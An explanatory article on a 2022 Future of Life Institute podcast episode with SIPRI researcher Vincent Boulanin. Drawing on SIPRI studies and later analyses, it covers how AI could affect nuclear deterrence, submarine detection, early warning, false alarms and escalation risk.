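# Vincent Boulanin on AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2022)

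## What is the episode, and what does a listener need to know first?

*Vincent Boulanin on the Dangers of AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems* is a 45-minute episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, released on 1 December 2022. Boulanin, the guest, is a political scientist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that has studied conflict, armaments and disarmament since 1966. In SIPRI's usage, "nuclear weapons systems" covers warheads and missiles, as well as the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the intelligence that feeds them, and the channels that would carry a launch order. Most of the debate about AI and nuclear war concerns these supporting systems.

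The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, including nuclear weapons and AI. The *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* announced that the institute had relaunched its podcast that autumn. It also promoted an open letter against nuclear escalation, when the war in Ukraine had made talk of nuclear strikes common. The episode's page doesn't name the interviewer, but it was almost certainly Gus Docker. He introduced himself as the new host in the 6 October episode, *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), and the institute's page *Gus Docker* lists him as the podcast's host and director.

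Between a short introduction and a trailer for the next episode, the conversation has eight chapters:

| Start | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 00:55 | What is strategic stability? | 1 min 50 s |
| 02:45 | How can AI be a positive factor in nuclear risk? | 7 min 32 s |
| 10:17 | Remote sensing of nuclear submarines | 9 min 33 s |
| 19:50 | Using AI in nuclear command and control | 4 min 31 s |
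| 24:21 | How does AI change the game theory of nuclear war? | 6 min 28 s |
| 30:49 | How could AI cause an accidental nuclear escalation? | 6 min 8 s |
| 36:57 | How could AI cause an inadvertent nuclear escalation? | 6 min 11 s |
| 43:08 | What is the most important problem in AI nuclear risk? | 1 min 31 s |

Submarines get the most time because, when hidden, they are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal for an enemy to destroy. Game theory, which comes up in the fifth chapter, is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. The two chapters on escalation depend on the difference between accidental escalation, which follows from an act nobody planned, and inadvertent escalation, which follows from a deliberate act by someone who did not foresee how the enemy would interpret it.

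The institute has not published a transcript, and its page for the episode still has "Coming soon" in its place. The chapter list shows that the host asked Boulanin for the most important problem, but not how he answered. The arguments below therefore come from his written work, mainly *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), a SIPRI report by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues. It was published two and a half years before the episode and may differ in places from what he said there.

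A second conversation, *Vincent Boulanin on Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), followed on 8 December, and Metacast, a podcast directory, lists it at 48 minutes. The episode opens by classifying the risks that AI and nuclear technology pose together, then turns to the use of AI by non-state actors (groups other than governments). Nearly ten minutes go to a chapter titled "A human should remain in the loop". The episode then covers automation bias (the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without checking it), the information leaders need before a launch decision, and Boulanin's general conclusion about machine learning in the military. The last ten minutes or so cover policy measures, whereas the first episode has no chapter on remedies.

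### Boulanin and the SIPRI study

Boulanin joined SIPRI in 2014, after earning a doctorate in political science in Paris. His SIPRI staff page, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, lists him as Senior Researcher and Director of the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. He has briefed the UN Security Council on emerging technologies and spoken several times to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, machines that could select and attack targets on their own. In 2024 he became a high-level expert to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

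His nuclear work started from a gap in those UN talks, which take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that does not deal with nuclear arms. Boulanin (2018) called this a major blind spot in *AI & Global Governance*, a short article for the United Nations University. He pointed out that AI and nuclear weapons had already been connected for half a century. From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union used early forms of AI to detect threats, plan how launch orders would travel, and target and guide missiles. Both were reluctant to let a machine make the launch decision. Only the Soviet Union pursued a fully automated command system, known as the Dead Hand, which it meant to use only if an attack had destroyed the Soviet command.

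In the same article, Boulanin doubted that newer AI would transform nuclear strategy any time soon, because it mostly extended existing uses. Nuclear forces are slow to adopt new technology (he noted that the US military allegedly still coordinated its nuclear operations with eight-inch floppy disks), and the people who certify such systems are reluctant to accept software that nobody can fully explain or test. He also argued that no state could yet use AI to credibly threaten another's ability to retaliate. He did expect AI to affect the risk of nuclear war, raising it in some ways and lowering it in others. The article already contains the outline of the later SIPRI work.

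The first large product of that work was *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a book of essays by 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States, including computer scientists, nuclear scholars and UN officials. It grew out of a workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018, and two companion volumes cover East Asia and South Asia. The contributors worried more about armed forces adopting ordinary AI without understanding its limits than about superintelligent machines resisting human control, which they broadly agreed should not be a major concern for governments. Several thought the greater nuclear danger might come from AI in conventional warfare, where faster fighting could push a frightened government towards using its nuclear weapons.

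The 2020 report closed the project. Boulanin wrote it with four SIPRI colleagues, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the two years of research. The team collected published material on the AI and weapons programmes of the eight countries that openly have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea. It left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. The team also held workshops for AI specialists and people who work on arms control and nuclear strategy, first regional ones in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo, and then one in New York that brought together participants from different regions.

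Boulanin and colleagues designed the study around regions because they expected the same technology to have different effects in different places, depending on how large and sophisticated the arsenals are, how quickly each state adopts new technology, and how tense and how mature the relations between rivals are. Better surveillance, for example, might matter far more between neighbours with small forces than between two states with large, well-hidden ones. They asked what AI could do for a nuclear force, what each state was investing in and why, how this might affect stability and the risk of war, and what governments could do about it.

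Published sources are good evidence of what governments want. At least 17 countries released an AI strategy or made a major policy announcement on AI between 2017 and early 2018, which is strong evidence that they cared about the technology but almost none about which software runs in a missile warning centre. States keep such details secret, and Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged that official sources offered little on how nuclear-armed states saw the role of AI in their nuclear forces. They claimed to offer no more than "informed speculation" about the net effect of AI on nuclear risk. A lack of public information is also hard to interpret, since a state may have automated nothing or may have hidden what it automated.

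In the 2019 volume, the chapter on American forces is all about machine learning, while the chapter on Russian forces is mostly about autonomy. Boulanin suggested that the two countries may take different approaches to AI in nuclear decisions. The contrast might also come from what each country chooses to publish, or from the interests of the two authors. Open sources alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

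Workshops have a different weakness. Experts are good at listing ways in which things could go wrong, and at noticing that a danger in South Asia has no counterpart in Europe, but they cannot supply a probability because there is no series of past nuclear wars to check one against. I would also discount their agreement somewhat. Boulanin thought it notable that contributors from different countries reached the same broad conclusion, but most of the essays were reworked from talks at the Stockholm workshop, and the contributors revised them in light of the discussion there, so they are not 14 independent opinions.

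Boulanin and colleagues also limited the study to narrow AI, meaning programs that carry out one kind of task, such as recognising objects in images or translating text, and that work reliably only under the conditions their designers intended. They left aside artificial general intelligence, a system with a human's broad ability to make sense of the world, which they considered science fiction for the foreseeable future. This limit matters more now than it did in 2020 because general-purpose models that write, plan and use other software fall outside most of what they examined.

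### The basic terms

The opening chapter is about strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states trust that their deterrents would survive an attack and so feel no pressure to strike first. A deterrent is the nuclear force a state keeps to discourage others from attacking it. Boulanin and colleagues adopt a definition of strategic stability in which nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build more of them (arms race stability).

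Suppose a state keeps all its missiles at ten bases, and its rival knows where every base is. This may not matter much in quiet times, but in a crisis the owner has a reason to launch before it loses the missiles, and the rival has a reason to destroy them before they fly. Each also knows that the other is thinking this way. Now suppose the owner moves some of the missiles to a submarine that the rival cannot find. A first strike no longer protects the rival from retaliation, and the owner no longer has to hurry. The definition depends on trust, so a state that wrongly believes its rival can find its submarines will feel the same pressure as one whose submarines really can be found.

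The hidden submarine gives its owner a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Philip Reiner, a former White House and Pentagon official who now runs the Institute for Security and Technology, explained in the October episode that a state must be able to prove it can take a strike and hit back, so it needs systems that still work after the strike as well as weapons that survive it. He granted that it is counterintuitive for a state to make nuclear war less likely by showing how well it could fight one.

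Early warning means the satellites, radars and software that detect and report a possible missile attack. These systems have a similar problem to household smoke alarms, where one sensitive enough to catch every fire will also go off over burnt toast, but a less sensitive one will some day miss a fire. With missiles, there is also very little time to find out whether a warning is real. Reiner recalled a US national security adviser of some decades ago saying publicly that he had three minutes to work out what a warning meant and take it to the president, who would then have four. Reiner thinks the time has shrunk since.

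In those minutes, leaders depend on nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which they consider, order and carry out a nuclear launch. Americans usually add "communications" to the name and shorten it to NC3. A command and control system has to make sure that the weapons work when a legitimate order comes and that nobody can use them otherwise. Reiner says the American version contains more than 200 separate systems. Other countries organise theirs quite differently. Britain, for instance, relies on submarines and so needs another kind of network. "AI in nuclear command and control" could therefore mean a program that recommends a launch or one that looks for intruders on a computer network, and these warrant very different levels of concern.

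Artificial intelligence is a loose label for computing techniques that handle problems that once required human thought. In discussing nuclear forces, Boulanin and colleagues single out machine learning and autonomy. Machine learning means building software by training it on data instead of writing every rule by hand. For example, the makers of an email spam filter train it on many messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and it learns the patterns that separate them. The filter may fail on kinds of messages that weren't in its training data, and its makers may struggle to explain why. Machine learning also needs many examples, and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency observed in the 2019 volume that many important military problems have few. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers who want to train a warning system on such attacks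 have to simulate them.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy because it senses the furniture, steers around it and returns to its charger while its owner is out. Machine learning can make such a machine more capable, but a simple one can run on hand-written rules. A system can also use machine learning and have little autonomy. For example, a program that ranks satellite photographs for an analyst may have learned everything it does from data, yet take no action until the analyst looks at the screen.

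## Would AI make nuclear deterrence more stable or less?

AI could help a state protect its nuclear weapons or help a rival find and destroy them. The episode starts with the benefits. In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues describe five uses of AI that could make relations between nuclear powers more stable.

Better warning and surveillance could give leaders a clearer picture while they still have time to think. AI could also protect the weapons and the networks around them by spotting intruders and predicting which parts are about to fail. It could help engineers build weapons that are harder to destroy before launch, such as unmanned submarines. It could improve the war games in which officials rehearse a crisis. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an online game called SIGNAL to see how players with small, very accurate nuclear weapons behave as a conflict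 escalates. Inspectors could also use AI to check whether states keep their arms control promises, by searching satellite images and trade data or detecting the tremors from a nuclear test.

Inspection is the most appealing of the five because it could reassure both sides at once. But it isn't clear what a good set of training examples of treaty violations would contain, and a state that meant to cheat could plant false examples. An accused government could also easily dismiss an accusation based on software whose output nobody can explain.

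The other uses mainly reassure the state that has them. When the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, political scientists call it a security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1951. Satellites and software that watch for an attack can also pick out targets, and an unmanned submarine that could survive a first strike could also carry one out. Boulanin and colleagues thought AI could weaken stability if a dominant power used it to threaten a weaker state's deterrent, but could strengthen stability if the weaker state used AI to catch up.

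Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, came to a similar view six years later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he sets out plausible arguments on both sides and finds no evidence that could settle them, because armed forces have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. But some of the arguments depend on physics and engineering, and more can be said about those.

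### Could AI find the submarines?

A ballistic missile submarine is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden, so an enemy cannot tell where retaliation would come from. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker who missed just one submarine would therefore not have won in any meaningful sense.

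Submarines are very hard to find because the sea is enormous and seawater blocks radar, which works well against ships and aircraft. Searchers mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are extremely quiet. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they occasionally collide.

The fear is that AI will make it cheap to search for submarines. Boulanin and colleagues repeatedly found a scenario in the literature in which navies release large numbers of inexpensive autonomous craft, on and below the surface, to detect, follow and perhaps attack submarines. Winter-Levy said AI software could combine sonar with instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and with satellite radar that might pick up the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Stupples, in a UK Defence Journal article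 that Armed Forces Press (2025) quoted, predicted that by the 2030s the oceans might become as transparent to sensors as the skies.

Naval experts reportedly regard this with "extreme scepticism". Water muffles and distorts the signals sensors need, and someone has to get the sensors to a useful place. Small underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. A network that covered the oceans would need sensors in hostile waters, where the other side could sabotage them. The other side could also jam the signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Better software helps only up to a point, because a sonar program that reacts to fainter sounds will also raise more false alarms.

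Recent research mostly supports the sceptics. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (which listens without emitting sound) improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. He thinks a threat to ballistic missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick even expects the new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them, since a navy can install and maintain sensors near its own coast much more easily than across a distant ocean.

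In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing that cost, rather than physics, has protected nuclear forces so far. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading country's costs for developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. That country could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to look for wakes, laser satellites to search as deep as 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites found.

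Cheap satellites would certainly help a searcher. But Pimpale concedes that wakes show up only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather. Sanchez considered sensors in space and still found a real gain only in sonar. Making satellites cheaper does not help their sensors penetrate seawater, so Sanchez seems to have the stronger argument, at least for the open ocean.

Some submarines must also pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and a navy can watch those chokepoints instead of searching a whole sea. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisy and partly because many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Boulanin and colleagues saw a similar problem for China, France, India and Britain, which have few boats and use routes that autonomous craft could easily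 monitor. They thought trailing a boat after it had passed would be much harder, since navies have procedures for shaking off a pursuer.

Horowitz has doubts even about the chokepoints, because he thinks monitoring the ones British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve too. Russia and China also protect their submarines by keeping them in bastions, areas near home that they can guard with aircraft, ships and other submarines. This makes an American hunt dangerous, but it ties up forces that both navies would like to use elsewhere.

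Small fleets are more at risk, as this report's own example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker finds each submarine at sea with probability *p*, and that finding one does not help find the others. The chance of finding all *n* of them is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.5, the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a single boat but only about a 6% chance of finding all of a group of four. To be 95% sure of finding all four, the attacker would need a *p* of almost 0.99.

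This reassurance disappears if the boats share a weakness. A new way of processing sonar might have a 50% chance of working, and expose every boat if it works and none if it doesn't. Each submarine would still have a 50% chance of being discovered, but so would the whole fleet, and adding more boats of the same design would not lower that chance.

A nuclear-armed state can see a rival filling an ocean with sensors, but Winter-Levy pointed out that it may not notice when the rival gets much better at analysing data it already collects. If AI improves faster than other states can adapt, this could open what he called a window of vulnerability. He and Lalwani still expect deterrence to hold, partly because no government could rehearse an attack on all of a rival's weapons. They are less confident if AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, and they want governments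 to plan for that even if they think it unlikely.

### Conventional strikes and missile defence

Weapons on land may be easier to find. Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through, and machine learning is good at sorting such material. Pictures for training a program to recognize the trucks are easy to find, since China drives them through Beijing in parades. Such a program could shrink the area an attacker had to search, and therefore the area it had to bomb.

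The owner can respond by using netting and decoys and by moving the trucks at night or under cloud. Horowitz adds that an attacker who locates a truck still has to pass the location to a weapon, which has to arrive before the truck drives off. A disarming strike would have to do this for every truck in a large country at about the same time.

An attacker could threaten a state's nuclear deterrent without using nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues describe how AI could improve stealthy drones, manoeuvring hypersonic vehicles, cyberattacks on command networks, and conventional missiles that evade air defences. A state that could not keep up with these advances would have reason to fear for its deterrent even in a war that began without nuclear weapons. Chinese and Russian experts have paid particular attention to this risk.

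Missile defence adds to the worry because an attacker with good defences needs to destroy only enough enemy missiles for its interceptors to stop the rest. But Lalwani explained that a defence against a large attack might have to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them all in less than 30 minutes. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, and rivals can hide that data or stage misleading tests. According to Winter-Levy, Washington was discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

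Pimpale thinks AI could also change the economics of missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, the attacker can't keep up. These prices are hypothetical, and the defender is worse off if each missile also releases cheap decoys. A state can also get around the defences, as Russia is trying to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

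Boulanin and colleagues point out that better defences may lead a state to turn to small nuclear weapons if it no longer believes that its conventional forces can get through. They also worry about putting nuclear weapons on drones, since it would be harder to keep direct human control over the weapons. Horowitz allows that such drones might make a small arsenal more secure, because they could stay at sea or in the air for months, but he expects most governments to reject anything that weakens their control over a nuclear weapon.

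### The incentive to strike first

Game theory helps explain why a partly vulnerable arsenal is dangerous even if nobody wants a war. In another example invented for this report, let *L* be a state's loss if its rival strikes first, and let *F* be its loss if it strikes first itself, which is high because the rival will retaliate with whatever it has left. If the state's leaders think the rival is about to attack with probability *q*, waiting means an average loss of *q* × *L*, and striking means a loss of *F*. Striking looks better once *q* is greater than *F*/*L*.

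If *L* is 100 and the rival's submarines are safe, retaliation will be terrible and *F* might be 95, so the leaders would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking first made sense. If AI lets them destroy much of the rival's force and *F* falls to 40, being 41% sure is enough. The rival can do the same calculation and has more reason to expect an attack, so its own *q* rises and it becomes more likely to strike first too.

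The formula simplifies real decisions. Leaders do not know *F* or *L*, and they have more than two choices, since they can also negotiate, scatter their forces or delay. The formula also leaves out conscience and public opinion. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but did not use them to attack it.

People also disagree about how easily *F* would fall. Winter-Levy said many academics think an attack that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve very little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. On this view, *F* stays close to 95 until an attacker can be confident of destroying almost all the weapons. American governments have long held instead that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty, and that attacking the enemy's weapons is worthwhile even if some survive. If leaders think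 like this, AI could affect their decisions without finding every submarine.

### Reactions to a rival's AI

The leaders in the example above act on what they believe about *F*, and they may be wrong. Boulanin and colleagues expected the latest advances in AI to take many years, if not decades, to become real military capabilities, but they thought the fear of those capabilities could do harm much sooner. Such a fear is hard to disprove. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but AI is software with many uses, and they can't judge its quality from the outside. Horowitz said in a 2026 interview in the Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, that most countries will not let foreigners plug into their nuclear systems to check how autonomous those systems are.

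Boulanin and colleagues consider five ways a frightened state might react and are most doubtful about the last two, higher alert and automated launch.

A state might enter a race to build military AI and lower its safety standards so as not to fall behind. There were already signs of competition in 2020. China, France, India, Russia, Britain and the United States had all published policy documents that treated AI as a source of national power, but none of these clearly connected AI with nuclear deterrence. Horowitz thinks people underestimate how much armed forces want their equipment to work.

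A state that could not win such a race might build more or better nuclear weapons instead. Russian strategists have openly discussed this as a response to American advances in conventional technology, and it might also tempt India, Pakistan and North Korea. Boulanin and colleagues did not expect those three to give up on new technology, so they would probably build up their arsenals as well as using AI. It is also hard to tell how much of any build-up is due to AI. Horowitz thinks China's recent expansion has several causes, including fear of an American first strike. Winter-Levy warned that measures to make weapons harder to destroy can also make accidents more likely, for example when crews drive missile trucks faster or junior officers receive the authority to launch.

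AI could also change nuclear doctrine. China and India have both promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and several experts at SIPRI's workshops thought that better American weapons and defences might lead countries with such a policy to abandon it. One participant said that American advances had so far had little effect on China's promise, but expected other countries to respond if AI threatened the survival of their forces. Both promises were already under strain, so AI would be only one possible cause if either government dropped its policy. Boulanin and colleagues called a switch from a defensive to an offensive posture a likely scenario for Russia, which was already considering one because of recent developments in its relations with the United States.

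Another option is to keep weapons on higher alert. In 2020 only Russia and the United States could launch nuclear weapons within minutes, while China, France, India, Pakistan and Britain needed longer, though less than a day. A quicker launch makes the weapons harder to destroy on the ground, but it leaves less time to discover a mistake. Some workshop participants doubted that AI alone would push a state this far. They found it believable only if relations between the nuclear powers were already getting dramatically worse.

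The most extreme reaction would be to automate retaliation so that a strike on the leadership could not prevent it. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimetr, which Horowitz and Winter-Levy both identify with the Dead Hand. In most accounts, Horowitz writes, the system would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and wait for a reply. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. This suggests that people would still have carried out the launch. Perimetr did not use AI in the modern sense, and historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

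Boulanin and colleagues thought the major nuclear powers were unlikely to seriously consider full automation, because it could fail catastrophically and their governments seemed to agree that it would be morally wrong. But in 2020 no formal agreement prevented a state from automating its command system, and Boulanin and colleagues could imagine North Korea trying it to discourage an attack on its leaders. Several governments have since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

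There are simpler ways to get a similar result. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country, and which may tell him to retaliate. This only works if the submarine survives. Horowitz argues more generally that the more a state trusts its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. The United States fits this pattern so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to other concerns at the Pentagon. Russia, which feels weaker in conventional weapons, has shown more interest in automation with Perimetr and Poseidon.

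If Horowitz is right, a state that stops trusting the safety of its submarines will find automation and early launch more attractive. He assumes that autocrats might be more tempted than democratic leaders, since they distrust their own officers and would like to depend on fewer of them, although they also hate to give up control. He worries most about North Korea but concedes that the problem could be much wider. Russia and China have feared for decades that an American attack could wipe out their leaders before they could respond, and arguably only the United States has a second-strike capability it can rely on.

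## How could AI turn a crisis into nuclear war?

Even if every submarine stays hidden, a nuclear war could begin because of a false warning or because leaders misread their rivals' actions. AI could raise or lower the risk of either, depending on where armed forces use it.

### From sensor to launch order

A launch order comes at the end of a chain. Sensors pick up signals, software turns them into a picture, officers judge whether it shows an attack, leaders decide what to do, and a network carries their order to the crews. The United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of this chain during the Cold War because both planned for launch on warning, which means firing back before the enemy's missiles land. Faster detection gave leaders a little more time to decide.

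Boulanin and colleagues saw the most promise for machine learning in surveillance and early warning, at the start of the chain. A surveillance drone could recognise an unusual movement of weapons without analysts having to search the footage. Other software could look for connections across images, intercepted messages and radar data, or estimate whether an enemy was preparing to attack.

They expected much less change in command and control. These systems were already highly automated, and a state that wanted to automate them further could use ordinary hand-written rules, which are easier to understand than machine learning. Most nuclear experts seemed to agree that machine learning should not be used there, although two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called in 2019 for a fully automated US system. AI could still do supporting work, such as flying drones that relay orders when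 satellites fail.

Publicly known American work mostly fits this picture. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. Scharre and Depp mention work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, but say the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The US Air Force also wants a single AI interface for its Minuteman III maintenance data, which TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (2026) describes as scattered across 60 disconnected systems.

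None of these programs would make the launch decision. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that this isn't enough, because it isn't clear how much control leaders have over the decision if they rely on assessments that AI produced, or have too little time to do otherwise. She points to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where armed forces already use AI in this way, but those wars are conventional, so they are weak evidence of how nuclear commands use AI now. Even less is known about Russia. According to some reports, it has upgraded Perimetr, its Cold War retaliation system, but outsiders cannot tell whether the upgrade includes AI.

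### Accidental escalation

Boulanin and colleagues think AI could make accidental escalation more likely by speeding up war. Suppose one side uses AI to find targets and issue orders in minutes instead of hours. Its rival has less time to respond, so it automates more of its own warning and planning. That speeds up the rival's forces, which leaves the first side with less time too. Each step makes sense for the side that takes it, but commanders on both sides end up with less time to check their systems' output.

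AI can turn a crisis into nuclear war even if no nuclear system uses it. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that AI in conventional forces could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis that might turn nuclear. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan already have especially little time, since missiles have only a short distance to fly. Chernavskikh and Palayer also worry that decision-support software, which analyses information and recommends actions, may push a commander towards acting even when nobody can explain its recommendation.

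Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can supervise the system well. One common failure is automation bias. For example, an officer who has seen a program give a thousand correct reports may stop checking new ones against the radar data.

Operators can also trust a system too little. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as an example of distrust in automation, although the fear and confusion of battle may explain the crew's error just as well.

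The operator may also lose situational awareness, meaning they no longer understand what is happening or why the system is reacting as it is. After hours of watching a machine work normally, they may need longer to catch up than an emergency allows. Boulanin and colleagues link this problem to Patriot, an American air-defence system that twice shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Training people to avoid all these failures at once is hard, because a crew taught to doubt the machine may also ignore a correct warning.

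### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the air defence force put its interceptor aircraft on alert. Officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. A software simulation of a Soviet strike had somehow entered the live display. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off another alarm, and the raw data again showed that it was false.

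Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported five missiles flying from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his team compared this with other intelligence but couldn't tell whether the attack was real. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm anyway, because he knew that the system had technical weaknesses and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

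Participants in SIPRI's workshops disagreed about what would happen if a machine-learning system made a similar mistake. Some feared that officers would check it less because it would usually be better than the older systems. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time". In his view, states that keep nuclear weapons on alert have learned not to launch because of a warning from one system. They compare several systems, and they could train each on different data.

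Others thought a poor or insecure state might lack the money or will to do this, and repeatedly brought up North Korea. However, North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems or operationally deployed nuclear weapons at the time, so a false alarm there seemed unlikely to start a war outside a deep crisis or armed conflict. Another worry was that officers would find it harder to tell whether a complex system had broken down or an enemy had tampered with it.

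A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the Russian expert's argument depends on independent systems. Suppose the chance of an attack at any moment is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000 when there is no attack. In ten million such moments, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. When an officer sees an alert, there is therefore about a 1% chance that it is real.

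If a second system with the same error rates also sounds an alert, and its errors are independent of the first system's, about 98 real attacks and 10 false alarms remain, so the chance of an attack is now about 91%. But if the second system always makes the same mistakes as the first, its alert adds no information.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alert | 1% |
| One alert from a system with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
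| Two alerts with independent errors | 91% |
| Two alerts, where the second system repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| Two alerts from systems that always err together | 1% |
| One alert in a crisis, when the chance of an attack was already 1 in 100 | 91% |

AI could help here by reducing false alarms. Agahi suggests it could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. But even if false alarms fell tenfold, ten out of eleven alerts in this example would still be false, and officers who had noticed the improvement might be too ready to believe the next alert.

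Machine learning could also make errors less independent. Engineers have to train warning systems on simulated attacks, and if they use similar simulations for different systems, the systems may all have the same blind spots. Software that merges all the sensor data into one assessment could also make errors harder to catch if officers stop checking the separate sources, since those checks are how they caught the errors of 1979 and 1980.

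The last row of the table helps explain why the workshop participants kept returning to political crises. Leaders who already expect an attack, perhaps wrongly, have good reason to take a single alert seriously. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons. They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much.

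### Inadvertent escalation

Inadvertent escalation starts with a misunderstanding, and AI can make misunderstandings more likely because it is hard to tell from the outside whether a system uses it. A drone that steers itself may look like one flown remotely, and a radar operator may not know whether the drone carries a camera or a bomb. Commanders may also send drones where they would hesitate to send a crew.

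One workshop participant described how this could go wrong near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base. Russian sensors detect an unknown underwater object that might be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo, so Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American surveillance detects the change, and the United States raises its alert level too. But the object is a surveillance drone belonging to one of America's non-nuclear allies, which has lost control of it and hasn't told Washington. American officials could honestly deny that it was theirs, but Russia might not believe them.

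Boulanin and colleagues considered this a remote possibility, and the participants did not think a misidentified drone would be enough to lead to the use of nuclear weapons in the near term. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it after about a week, and relations did not suffer much. India and Pakistan carried out airstrikes on each other's territory in February 2019, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. The participants worried more about Russia and the United States, which both keep nuclear weapons on alert, and about encounters underwater, where it is hard to identify objects or signal intentions.

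Chernavskikh and Palayer point to a different problem, which specialists call entanglement, where states use some of the same equipment for conventional and nuclear war. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. During a conventional war, a state might use AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite, intending only to weaken the enemy's conventional forces. But the enemy could conclude that its nuclear deterrent is under attack.

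Someone outside the conflict could also deliberately cause a misunderstanding. Boulanin and colleagues discuss a fake video that appears to show American soldiers killed by chemical weapons in Syria. US nuclear doctrine might allow a nuclear response to such an attack, so people could start to debate whether to retaliate. Another video might appear to show the United States putting its nuclear forces on high alert, which could lead other states to do the same.

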